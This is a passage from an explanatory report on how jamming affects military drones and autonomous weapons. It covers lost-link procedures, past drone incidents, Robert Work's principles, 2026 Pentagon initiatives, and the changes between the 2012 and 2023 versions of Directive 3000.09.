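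This part of the report proposed better mission software on the drone, so that it could avoid threats and respond properly when communications failed. That is an argument for drones that fly and replan by themselves. The board also recognized that if the United States attacked a rival's homeland, more autonomy on the rival's drones would defeat American attempts to stop them by jamming.

The Defense Science Board went further in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). It listed six problems that autonomy could ease, including "intermittent communications", the need for rapid decisions, and the danger of some missions. One of its proposed experiments was a minefield of lethal underwater drones, at an estimated cost of $60 million over three years.

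An uncrewed submarine, perhaps close to 100 feet long, would carry smaller vehicles or torpedoes to an area such as the approach to a harbor. There they would wait or search, comparing the sounds and radio emissions of passing ships with a database of signatures. When one recognized an enemy ship, it would steer toward it and explode. The experiment would use a harmless substitute for the explosive.

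This is a proposal for weapons that choose their targets. They resemble CAPTOR, but their targets are surface ships, which share the water with merchant ships and fishing boats. The board imagined mines that could distinguish "between fishing vessels and fighting ships", a much harder task than listening for submarines in deep water.

Even so, the design reserved one decision for a human after the weapons had left port. Someone would send the large submarine or its torpedoes a message to activate them, perhaps hidden in a sound that imitated local shipping or sea animals. The board made underwater command and control a key requirement of the experiment's second phase. A link too poor for video or steering may still carry a single command, and for some missions that command may be the most important one.

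### Robert Work's 2021 principles

Work returned to the subject in 2021, nearly four years after he left the Pentagon. His paper proposes seven principles for using weapons with autonomous functions, mainly to establish who is responsible for an attack and when a human has to decide.

Under these principles, only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could end in someone's death, including activating a weapon that selects its own targets. Human responsibility never passes to the machine. Once a person has deliberately decided on a lawful attack, the weapon may complete the remaining steps without further supervision. Work holds that this satisfies the Pentagon's requirement of appropriate human judgment as long as the weapon's choice is tied directly to the person's decision. Commanders may have a person monitor the weapon and be able to stop it, but they don't have to in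 every case.

This goes further than his speeches as deputy secretary, which allowed exceptions only where events moved too fast for people. By 2021 he no longer needed a separate exception for an offensive weapon that selects a target out of contact, because he treated activating the weapon as the human decision. The conclusion that weapons must act "without human input" is therefore too strong for Work's version, since he would say only that they may act without *further* input.

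His reasons have little to do with jamming. His example is the CBU-105, whose 40 munitions strike within seconds of release. Supervising them individually would take 40 operators, which he considers absurd. This argument is convincing for munitions that fall on vehicles a person has just selected, but less so for a weapon that searches alone for an hour, because one operator with a working link would have plenty of time to look at a picture.

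The principles also require the person who authorizes an attack on a specific target to have enough information about the weapon, the target and the surroundings, including any civilians in the area, to judge whether the attack is lawful. But a force that has lost contact with its weapons because of jamming may also have lost contact with the drones and satellites that supply this information. In that case, the same jamming that gives the military more reason to launch an autonomous weapon also weakens its grounds for thinking that the attack would be lawful.

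Paul Scharre, an analyst who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, commented on Work's draft. In his book *Army of None* (2018), Scharre counts lost communications and speed among the main military reasons for wanting such weapons, but he is more cautious than Work about what people give up when they can no longer intervene.

### What Pentagon leaders argued in 2026

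General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, came close to making the argument from lost communications in a speech to an Air Force conference on September 16, 2026. He described small attack drones in Ukraine that use computer vision to "continue to drive towards targets" after they lose GPS or their links (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). He told commanders to assume that their forces would be "hunted by autonomous systems, jammed across the spectrum, and tracked in real time".

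The drones in Caine's example keep going toward a target, which shows that cheap weapons can finish an attack under jamming. That is valuable to a small unit with no other precise weapon. Caine didn't claim that the drones could also search an area and pick the right thing to hit, and his example isn't evidence that they can.

Two weeks later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. He presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and in targeting with artificial intelligence (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He concluded from the war in Ukraine that no single type of drone wins wars and that a military needs a system for adapting quickly. The command would bring purchasing and operations together so that troops, engineers and companies could keep changing their equipment.

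The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. The department needs legislation from Congress to establish it and aims to do so by October 1, 2027. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt is preparing for it. The team's leaders are Owen West, a former Marine on leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief petty officer. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each military service would also set up its own component of the command.

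West and Strasiser have argued mostly from speed and cost. In an open letter in October, they proposed measuring success by how fast a battlefield problem gets a solution that the military can produce in quantity (*Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). On November 30 they sent senior officials a one-page memo with deadlines, including January 7, 2027, for nominating a commander. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes its mission statement, which refers to "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange" (making the enemy spend more than the United States does) but doesn't mention jamming.

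The word "autonomous" in the command's name is therefore weak evidence that the Pentagon has accepted the argument from lost communications. The command's mission statement would fit a large fleet of cheap remote-controlled drones almost as well. The command may still move toward more autonomy because of jamming once it starts buying equipment, since a remote-controlled drone that fails under jamming is poor value even if it is cheap.

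### Losing the power to recall a weapon

Jamming creates demand for autonomous weapons, but it also removes the usual safeguard against their mistakes, because a commander who loses contact with a weapon cannot call it back. If a ceasefire begins or a hospital ship enters the search area, nobody can send the weapon new instructions. The Defense Science Board wrote in 2016 that people must be able to intervene in an autonomous system or stop it when something goes wrong, "as it will sooner or later". The board also observed that businesses can leave the hard parts of a job to people, but the military may be unable to do so when an enemy is interfering.

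Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that nobody can recall an artillery shell either. Work argues that a general requirement for live supervision would hold guided weapons to a standard that militaries have never applied even to unguided ones. The requirement might also push commanders toward less precise weapons that do more harm to bystanders.

This is a good reply for a missile that arrives within minutes, before much can change, but it gets weaker as the flight gets longer, because a weapon that searches for hours may meet a situation that its commander never considered. Engineers can limit the danger by making the weapon stop after a set time or at a set boundary, but within those limits it still can't receive a warning. Under Work's last principle, commanders should act if they have evidence that a weapon is behaving wrongly, but if the weapon is out of contact, they can do little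 except refuse to launch another.

### Partial jamming and the cost of mistakes

Critics can also object that jamming is seldom complete, so the argument treats the worst case as normal. Supporters answer that commanders can't know beforehand which links will survive, so the weapon has to be ready for the worst case. That is a sound reason to give the weapon a way to function without its link, but it need not choose a new target. Depending on the mission, it could return, wait or attack a target that a person approved earlier.

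A simple calculation shows how much jamming can contribute to the case for letting it choose. Suppose that the link fails with probability *p* just when the operator would have made the decision. A weapon without permission to choose then attacks nothing. A weapon with permission hits a proper target with probability *q* and a wrong one with probability *e*. If a proper hit is worth *V* and a wrong hit costs *C*, the permission adds on average:

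p × (qV − eC)

Heavier jamming increases *p*, which makes the gain or loss bigger, but the part in parentheses determines whether it is a gain or a loss. With invented figures of 70 percent for a proper hit and 5 percent for a wrong one, the permission is worth giving only if a wrong hit is less than 14 times as bad as a proper hit is good. An attack on a warship far from shipping lanes might meet that condition, while an attack on a truck near a village probably wouldn't. Jamming may also reduce *q* and increase *e* by cutting off fresh information about the target. A favorable average doesn't override the limits set by the law of war, which requires an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians.

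### If rivals build them anyway

People often add that China or Russia will build autonomous weapons whatever the United States does. In 2016, the Defense Science Board asked how the United States could compensate for opponents with "very different rules of engagement" for lethal autonomous systems. The worry is reasonable, but it is a separate argument about competition, which would apply even if every communications link worked perfectly.

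The argument from speed also depends on communications. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that experts expected faster data processing and machine-to-machine communication to push people into supervisory roles, especially if militaries used drone swarms. That forecast assumes the machines can communicate, so jamming could undermine it.

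Competition also doesn't determine which weapon the United States should build. In 2012 the Defense Science Board warned against "mirroring", or assuming that the best counter to an enemy's advanced autonomous drone is a more advanced American one. A gun or a cheap interceptor might be better. The crew of such a weapon often sit close enough to control it by cable, so jamming gives them little reason to let the weapon decide when to fire. But a large enough attack might leave them no time to decide themselves.

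## What military drones do when their link fails

When a drone stops receiving its operator's commands, which crews call a lost link, its autopilot can keep it flying but needs a destination. Crews therefore store a plan in advance for where the aircraft should go, how long it should wait there and how the flight should end if nobody regains control. The plan is meant to bring the aircraft down without hurting anyone, not to finish the mission.

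There is no standard procedure for a drone that loses its link. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a student project for MITRE, found that procedures varied among manufacturers and operators, so air traffic controllers had trouble predicting what a drone would do.

### From a missed signal to a parachute

The RQ-7B Shadow, a reconnaissance drone, has one of the simpler procedures. *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*, a set of instructions for its crews, gives the whole sequence:

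1. The drone stops receiving commands, and a 15-second timer runs.
2. If the link is still down, the drone flies straight to a holding point, at 2,000 feet above the ground or at its assigned altitude if that is lower.
3. It circles there for up to an hour while the crew try to reconnect.
4. If they fail, the drone shuts off its engine, so that it can't damage the parachute, and then releases the parachute.

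The crew enter all of this into the flight plan before launch. They have to choose the holding point with care, because the drone may come down there.

The timer's length is a compromise. At 120 kilometers per hour, a drone travels half a kilometer in 15 seconds with nobody in control. A one-second timer would cut that to about 33 meters, but the drone would then abandon its task whenever a hill or its own wing briefly blocked the antenna.

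Some plans begin with a climb, which takes the drone above high ground and may restore a line of sight to the operator's antenna. If the link is being jammed, however, the extra height can make reception worse.

Larger aircraft can stay up for many hours, so their crews have more to plan. The MQ-9 Reaper is an armed drone that crews often fly by satellite from another continent. Its stored plan for a lost link, the emergency mission, is a series of waypoints leading back toward a base. Under *AFMAN11-2MQ-9V3* (2023), the U.S. Air Force manual for MQ-9 crews, pilots keep revising this route in flight to avoid storms, high ground, restricted airspace and enemy threats, and they check its status at least once an hour. On the way home they delete each waypoint as they pass it, presumably so that the drone won't turn back to an old one. They keep deleting waypoints until the whole route lies within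 direct radio range of the crew at the base, typically 70 nautical miles.

Pilots also have to plan for the turn the drone would make if it lost its link. When they fly low near mountains, they stay at least a nautical mile from high ground and add room for that turn and for the wind.

If the RQ-4 Global Hawk, an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft that flies above 50,000 feet, loses its command links, it follows a lost-link route programmed before takeoff. The pilot tells air traffic controllers where it is likely to go. The U.S. Air Force's *ACCMAN11-2RQ-4V3* (April 2, 2026) normally requires at least two working command links for a flight.

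Planners also choose places where a Global Hawk in serious trouble can crash. "Termination points" are on unpopulated land, and "ditch points" are in water away from shipping lanes and oil rigs. Air Combat Command's director of operations approves these points in the United States, and the host country approves those on its territory or in its waters. Planners may load only approved points. If the aircraft can reach neither a runway nor an approved point, the pilot's last resort is to let it crash on course.

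### Drones that never came back

A stored plan is useful only if the aircraft can still fly it. In September 2017, a crew in Nevada took over an MQ-1B Predator that was 16 hours into a combat support mission overseas, and lost video and control within a minute. The Predator should then have flown the emergency mission its pilot had set. Radar operators and a nearby fighter found no definite sign of it along that route, and searchers had found no wreckage by the time the investigation ended. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* attributes the loss to a lost link that nobody could restore, for unknown reasons.

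Sometimes a drone loses its link because the aircraft itself is failing. In May 2015, an MQ-9 over Afghanistan stopped responding to its pilot, went into a steep turn and lost all contact about four minutes later. No emergency route would have saved it, because several of its systems had failed. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Accident Investigation Board Report* concluded that lightning had caused the failures by striking the aircraft or passing very close to it.

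A 2014 Washington Post investigation, carried by the Daily Herald, found that links had failed or been disrupted in more than a quarter of the worst military drone crashes. The figure doesn't show how many of those crashes the lost link caused, since a damaged aircraft often loses contact on its way down. But it suggests that links were fragile even in wars where the other side had little ability to jam them.

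### What happens to the weapons

Weapons normally stay on the aircraft during a lost-link procedure, because the emergency mission only sets a route and firing requires a separate action by the crew. The U.S. Air Force requires MQ-9 crews to keep both the master arm switch and the trigger off until they intend to release a weapon. If the link fails before then, the aircraft has received no order to fire, so it keeps its missiles whether it flies to the holding point, returns to base or crashes. A Predator that lost contact in April 2009 crashed with a Hellfire missile on board, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). Searchers recovered the wreckage the next day, but in enemy-controlled territory, someone else might have reached the missile first.

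A link failure is more dangerous just after the crew fire. A laser-guided Hellfire flies toward a spot of light that a crew member aims using a laser in the drone's camera turret. Without a link, the drone may keep tracking the target by itself, so the missile could still hit, but the crew member can't correct the aim if the target drives off or move the spot away if a bystander appears.

According to the manual for MQ-9 crews, even a brief break in the link could switch the aircraft from the training laser used in practice attacks to the real targeting laser. Crews must watch for such breaks and, if they notice one, make the laser safe and reset it.

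### Small drones and weapons with no way home

Small drones have much simpler plans. DroneUp, an American drone delivery company, uses an autopilot that starts flying back to the launch point after five seconds without contact. Even if the link recovers, the drone keeps heading home until its pilot intervenes. Skydio, an American drone manufacturer, lets the operator set that delay.

A small drone often relies on GPS to find its way back to its launch point. If it loses GPS and its command link together, DroneUp has it land where it is, and warns that wind may push it sideways as it descends. This is sensible over a suburb, where losing both at once should be rare. On a battlefield, jammers often target both, and the people jamming a drone will probably capture it if it lands.

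Loitering munitions are a harder case. These small one-way aircraft carry a built-in warhead and circle until an operator picks a target, then dive into it. Most can't land, and one flying back with a live warhead could endanger its own side's troops. An hour in a holding pattern may also use up the fuel or battery the munition needs to attack.

Designers can have a munition that loses contact circle briefly in case the link returns, disarm itself and crash in an empty place, or continue toward a target that the operator has already selected. Disarming prevents an unwanted strike but wastes the munition. If the munition continues, the strike can still happen, but nobody can call it off. An owner can easily afford to lose one inexpensive munition by disarming it, but if every munition disarmed itself on losing contact, an opponent with reliable jamming could make the owner lose them all.

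### Three aircraft that went the wrong way

On September 13, 2009, controllers in the United States lost control of an armed MQ-9 on a combat mission over Afghanistan. The drone should have turned for home, but it stayed on a course out of the country toward Tajikistan, and repeated attempts to regain control failed. The Air Force sent an F-15E fighter to bring it down, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), published after WikiLeaks released Pentagon documents on the incident. The fighter's missile hit the drone's engine. Controllers then regained contact, too late to save the aircraft, and steered it into a mountain.

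The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* reported no civilian injuries or property damage. When Harwood asked about the cause for *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*, a spokesman declined to speculate. These early statements don't show whether the emergency route was wrong or some fault kept the aircraft from following it. Either way, the last safeguard was a crewed fighter close enough to catch the drone, which the Air Force could count on over Afghanistan in 2009 but might not have in a war against China.

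The following August, the Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland. Its software should have brought it straight back to the airfield, but it flew northwest for more than 20 miles and entered the restricted airspace around the capital. A Navy spokesman told CBS News that the helicopter was still about 40 miles from Washington (*Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*). The operators regained control by switching to another ground station, according to FlightGlobal.

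The Navy traced the helicopter's failure to a software fault, not jamming, and The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) added that a user's mistake had contributed. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that the Fire Scout was flying again on October 10, after the Navy had restricted its operations and updated the software. Returning home is itself an autonomous function, so engineers have to test it like any other, and it may fail when nobody can take over.

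The third case is the most relevant to jamming and the least certain. In December 2011, Iran displayed an American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy reconnaissance drone. American officials said it had malfunctioned over western Afghanistan and glided across the border, while Iran's military said it had brought the drone down with a cyber attack, according to Good Morning America.

An unnamed Iranian engineer gave the Christian Science Monitor a more detailed story. He said Iran had cut the drone's communications and then altered its GPS position so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan. Goldsmith (2011) doubted this in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*, and a senior American official told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous".

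The physical evidence doesn't settle the matter. The Los Angeles Times' *Drone that crashed in Iran may give away U.S. secrets* carried comments by Loren Thompson of the Lexington Institute, a Washington think tank. He reasoned that a working drone would have gone home, so a mechanical fault was the most likely cause and Iran probably had only wreckage. Iranian television then showed an aircraft that looked nearly whole, which counts against his claim about wreckage but not necessarily his claim about a fault. Government Executive's *Officials* (2011) reported that American officials and engineers suspected the navigation system. A stable aircraft might come down fairly gently after such a failure. Both governments had reasons to prefer their own version. A malfunction seems more likely, mainly because the engineer's account came from one anonymous source and would have required Iran to deceive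 a military navigation system.

If the engineer was right, however, the drone's safety procedure led to its capture, because a lost-link plan is unsafe when the navigation it relies on is wrong. Cutting the link would have made the drone head for base by itself, and the false position would have made its autopilot steer for a point in Iran instead.

### How going home helps an opponent

In peacetime, returning to base is nearly always the right choice. It saves an expensive aircraft, keeps it away from other traffic and gives controllers a route they can clear. In war, the same rule allows an opponent to end a mission without shooting the aircraft down, just by jamming the link until the timer runs out.

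Suppose a reconnaissance drone's holding point is 20 kilometers from the area it is watching, just outside the jammer's range. Each time the drone approaches and loses its link, it returns to the holding point, where its crew regain control and send it in again. At 120 kilometers per hour, each round trip takes 20 minutes and produces hardly any useful pictures. The jammer's crew can switch it off between approaches, which makes them harder to find. The Ukrainian unit exploited a similar rule when it ran Russian drones out of fuel by turning its jammer on and off.

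Predictability can also make a drone easier to attack. Air traffic controllers want a drone to follow the same route to the same point every time it loses contact. An opponent who has seen this a few times can put a missile launcher near that point, then jam the link to send drones there. Pilots therefore have good reason to revise the route during a flight, as MQ-9 crews do, but they can't revise it after the jamming starts.

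The obvious remedy for a lost link is a second one on another frequency or through another satellite. The Global Hawk's two links protect it well against equipment failure, but less well against an opponent who can jam both.

A drone can also continue its mission after losing its link. According to its manual, an MQ-9 flying a preplanned low-level route with an up-to-date emergency mission stays on that route if the link fails. The Air Force includes this rule to keep the drone from turning into high terrain, but it also shows that a lost link need not end a flight. With the right software, a reconnaissance drone could fly the rest of its route, take pictures and deliver them when it regains contact or lands. The delay might be acceptable for mapping trenches but might make the pictures useless for tracking a moving convoy.

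In 2012, the Defense Science Board proposed software that replans a route in flight. A drone could then look for a place with a better signal instead of following a fixed path, which would make it harder to ambush but also harder for friendly air defenses and other pilots to predict.

An armed drone that loses its link can also keep flying its route and searching with its sensors without being allowed to attack. Pentagon policy separately restricts what a weapon may engage once it has lost contact. If the drone stayed out of contact, it would bring its missiles home, but it might also bring back a target's location. If it reconnected in time, its crew could decide whether to strike. Jamming would then delay an attack instead of ending the mission.

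### Uncrewed combat aircraft and boats

The choice is more pressing for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside crewed fighters. If these jets went home at every interruption, the fighter pilots would lose support just as the enemy began to resist. But the fighters are much closer to the jets than any base is, so jamming that cuts the jets off from the base may leave their link to the fighters intact. A sensible plan would have a jet try that shorter link first, then go to an agreed meeting point, and return home only if both fail. The jet would also have to keep a safe distance from the fighters while nobody was controlling it.

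A boat that loses its link can stop its engine and float, which no airplane can do. This saves fuel and gives the operator hours or days to reconnect. It is a safe response on an empty test range but a poor one in a busy strait, where a drifting boat endangers other ships and an opponent can tow it away.

An explosive attack boat that loses its link poses the same problem as a loitering munition, but it stays dangerous for longer. A munition runs out of power and falls within minutes or hours, whereas the boat could drift for days with a live warhead, so the boat's designers need a way to disarm it that works without a command.

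## Pentagon rules for weapons that lose communications

An armed drone that loses its communications link may still have the missiles, fuel and sensors to attack a target. Whether its designers may let it do so depends mainly on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive binds the whole department, but it is an internal order, not a law, and the department's leaders can rewrite it. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved a new version in January 2023.

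President Trump ordered another update in June 2026 and gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue it. The Pentagon does not appear to have made a new version public by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is still the rule as far as outsiders can tell.

The directive doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon, and the American defense website War on the Rocks treats the belief that it does as a myth. All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and certain weapons also need approval from three senior officials. The directive doesn't cover mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, or unarmed drones, so it doesn't apply to an unarmed reconnaissance drone that flies the rest of its route after being jammed.

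### The lost-communications sentence of 2012

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, such as drones, to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapons would engage only targets that an authorized human operator had already selected.

Suppose an operator orders a drone to attack a particular missile launcher, then loses the link to jamming. Under the 2012 sentence, the drone could still strike that launcher. If the launcher had driven away, the drone could not attack a nearby radar instead, however well its software recognized radars. The word "degraded" extended the rule to partial jamming, in which a link might still carry a few commands but no video.

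The sentence did not cover weapons on crewed ships and aircraft, such as a missile fired by a destroyer's crew. It was part of a list of weapons that could go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process. A weapon that did not fit the list could still go ahead if three senior officials agreed, so a drone that chose new targets after losing its link needed their approval.

### The January 2023 reissue

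The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has no such sentence. It mentions lost links only in the glossary, which lists "communications degradation" and jamming among the things that can make a weapon fail. The 2012 glossary had the same list.

The Pentagon does not appear to have explained the deletion publicly. Michael Horowitz, then its director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that the new version contained "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". According to Breaking Defense, he said the timing was determined by a rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. This is credible, because the 2012 directive was set to expire on November 21, 2022. The Pentagon's news service attributed the update to advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and the security environment, and reported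 that the core of the policy was unchanged (Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

None of these public statements deals with lost communications. They wouldn't support a critic who read the deletion as a quiet decision to let disconnected weapons choose their own targets, or a defender who said the drafters had cut a redundant sentence.

Other changes in the same reissue also affect a weapon without a link, and some of them made the rules stricter:

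| Subject | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets | No specific rule |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant conditions |
| Weapon that can't stay within its limits | Must stop or "seek" an operator's input | Must stop or "obtain" an operator's input |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A discrete group, not a class or type of target |
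| Minimizing failures | No explanation of the term | Means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" |

The drafters also shortened "human operator" to "operator" in several places. This matters less than it may seem, because the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

### What still applies when the link fails

Much of the old restriction follows from two passages that remain. The first defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The second exempts such weapons from senior review, but only if they have no mode "in which they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system".

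Software that lets a drone choose a new target after it loses its link is a mode of this kind, even if the drone is under remote control nearly all the time. A drone with that software needs the senior officials' approval, as it did in 2012. The same reasoning also applies to a missile fired from a crewed ship, which the deleted sentence did not cover.

But the definition depends on what a weapon's makers intend, whereas the 2012 sentence specified what engineers had to prevent. If jamming causes a drone's software to malfunction and the drone attacks something its operator never selected, it may still count as semi-autonomous because nobody intended the attack.

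The directive covers accidents like this under a general duty to minimize failures that could cause an unintended engagement. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, or unacceptable collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The 2023 revision added that minimizing failure doesn't mean pursuing the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

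That is sensible in general, since a weapon that never fires is safe but useless. But when a weapon has lost its link, holding fire is the most obvious way to avoid a mistake, and the 2012 sentence required this unless an operator had already selected the target. Under the general duty, officials must instead judge how much risk is acceptable.

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must be able to complete its attack within a period and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". A weapon without a communications link can't obtain that input, so it has to stop.

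Suppose a commander allows a loitering munition to search a square 10 kilometers on each side for 60 minutes, and jamming cuts its link after 20. The munition may keep searching for the remaining 40 minutes if its approval covers attacks of this kind. If it finds a target at minute 58 that is three minutes' flight away, it has to break off, because the attack would end at minute 61. With a working link, the operator could have extended the time limit.

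The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters only for weapons under jamming. Read literally, the 2012 wording would have allowed a weapon to send a request that nobody received and then continue, whereas the 2023 wording requires it to get an answer first.

Losing contact alone does not trigger this duty, so the protection depends on the time and area limits the commander sets. The directive sets no maximum for either, and a commander who gives a weapon six hours and an entire strait has hardly restricted it. The weapon also has to determine its position to stay inside its area, which it may not be able to do if an opponent is spoofing satellite navigation.

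The directive also doesn't specify what a weapon should do after it terminates an attack, so its designers have to choose a lost-link procedure.

Weapons that use artificial intelligence must also meet the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability "to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A commander can't do this after losing communications with the weapon. Engineers could try to make the weapon detect its own unintended behavior and shut down, but a fault that causes it to mistake a ferry for a warship may also prevent it from detecting the error. The directive doesn't settle whether self-deactivation would satisfy this principle.

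### A chosen ship, a named flotilla and any ship of a type

Three missiles that lose contact just after launch can fall into different categories, depending on the order their crews gave them.

**A missile fired at a chosen ship is semi-autonomous.** The crew selected an individual target, and losing the link doesn't change that. The definition expressly includes "fire and forget" missiles, which find the target with their own seekers after launch. Crews firing them must follow procedures that maximize the chance that, when the seeker switches on, only the selected target will be in its view, which the directive calls the "acquisition basket".

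The category therefore depends on how the crew prepared the attack, not on what the missile hits. If a ferry sails into the basket and the missile strikes it, this is an unintended engagement by a semi-autonomous weapon. But a missile designed with a fallback, such as attacking any other warship when it can't find the chosen one, would have an autonomous mode and need senior review, even if its crews never planned to use that mode.

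A missile sent at a particular flotilla is also semi-autonomous, even though it selects which ship to hit. The 2023 glossary defines a specific target group as "a discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, formation of tanks, or flight of aircraft.

This case is harder in practice because a flotilla can change while the missile is in flight. Suppose the crew selected three warships, and a tanker joined them after the link failed. No operator selected the tanker, so the missile shouldn't attack it, but the missile can avoid it only if it can distinguish the tanker from the warships. If the warships split up and mix with another group, it isn't clear that the group the crew selected still exists. The directive contains no rule for either situation. The classification of the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile is in dispute partly because it can attack ships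 in a group.

Under the Pentagon's rules, a missile ordered to find and sink any destroyer of a certain model is autonomous, because the crew has chosen only a category and the missile selects the ship. The glossary does not count a broad class of targets, or even a single type "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft", as a target selected by an operator. The Pentagon can still build and use this missile, but normally only after senior review.

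The target list in Robert Work's Saipan example contained only types of ship, so a machine that followed it would be autonomous under the 2023 definition. When Work gave the example in 2016, the directive used the term "specific target group" without defining it, so someone could have argued that "the enemy carriers near Saipan" was such a group. That argument would be much weaker now, unless the commander meant one particular formation of carriers.

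Under a broad order, fewer hits also count as unintended. If the crew chose one destroyer and the missile sinks another, the engagement was unintended. The same sinking would be intended if the crew had ordered an attack on any destroyer of that model, even if they didn't know the ship was there. The law of war still applies, and a destroyer of that model could belong to a neutral country because navies sell ships to one another.

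The line is therefore clearest at the extremes. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions become difficult to apply across different target groups, and favors updating them over replacing them. For disconnected weapons, an update could usefully explain when a target group remains the same group as its members move, since nobody can correct the weapon's judgment en route.

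### Senior review and its exemptions

Senior officials must approve a weapon twice. Before formal development, the engineering stage that follows early research and preliminary design, the weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before troops can use it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

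The reviewers check that the weapon allows appropriate human judgment, stays within its time and area limits, and accounts for risks to non-targets. They also need evidence from realistic tests, including tests against possible enemy actions, so a developer can't test a weapon only with clear radio links. A working group from across the department collects the information for them. Horowitz told reporters that this group, new in 2023, didn't change who had to approve a weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

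In one of the tests before fielding, developers must show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to fix unintended behavior. This helps with weapons that have not yet been launched, but not with one already flying without a communications link.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or "expected adversarial countermeasures" later differ substantially from what officials approved. Jamming could make new reviews frequent, because opponents may change their methods faster than a Pentagon program can get approval from three senior officials. But officials have some room to decide that a new jamming technique isn't a substantial change.

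The same rule bars commanders from modifying a weapon so that it falls outside the exemptions unless they have specific approval. If jammers kept defeating a unit's remote-controlled attack drones, the unit would need approval from Washington before loading software that let the drones pick their own targets.

Besides semi-autonomous weapons, the exemptions cover autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment. They also cover some operator-supervised defensive weapons, which may select objects such as incoming missiles, but not people, to defend a base or a crewed ship or aircraft against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle manually. In 2023 the Pentagon extended this second exemption to the defense of deployed drones and uncrewed vessels.

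Supervision means that an operator can stop the weapon "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". On a crewed ship, this may require only a cable and a switch. An operator hundreds of miles from an uncrewed boat can supervise the gun protecting it only over a communications link, and an attacker has good reason to jam that link just before firing missiles at the boat. Jamming would leave the gun unsupervised, even though it was exempted because an operator would supervise it.

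The directive doesn't specify whether the exemption still applies when the gun loses contact. It may still apply during a temporary loss, because the definition refers to how engineers designed the weapon. A cautious designer would make the gun stop firing without a link, but that would leave the boat defenseless just when it needed protection. A compromise would be to let the gun fire only at objects flying fast and straight at the boat.

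### The waiver for urgent military need

Any of the senior reviewers may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic lists the waiver among the policy's significant loopholes. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for keeping it but credited the 2023 version of the policy with better design constraints.

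Their concern applies particularly to jamming. The argument for an urgent waiver would probably be strongest early in a war, when jamming had unexpectedly disabled the weapons a force relied on. Officials would also know least then about how a replacement behaves under the new conditions, because nobody would have had time to test it.

The waiver covers only the senior approvals and the checks that go with them, not the design requirements elsewhere in the directive. A weapon with a waiver must still stop, or obtain an operator's input, if it can't complete its attack within its limits. The 2012 version explicitly excluded the legal review from the waiver. The 2023 version has no such exception, but a separate paragraph requires the military services to legally review all the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons they buy or modify. Under a waiver, the services would therefore still have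 to do the legal review, but senior officials would not have to check that it had been done.

Outsiders know little about how these rules work in practice. Lawfare, a website on national security law, cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review. That finding is seven years old and can't show whether developers were avoiding autonomous weapons, fitting their designs into the exemptions, or getting approvals in secret.

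### The 2026 order to update the directive

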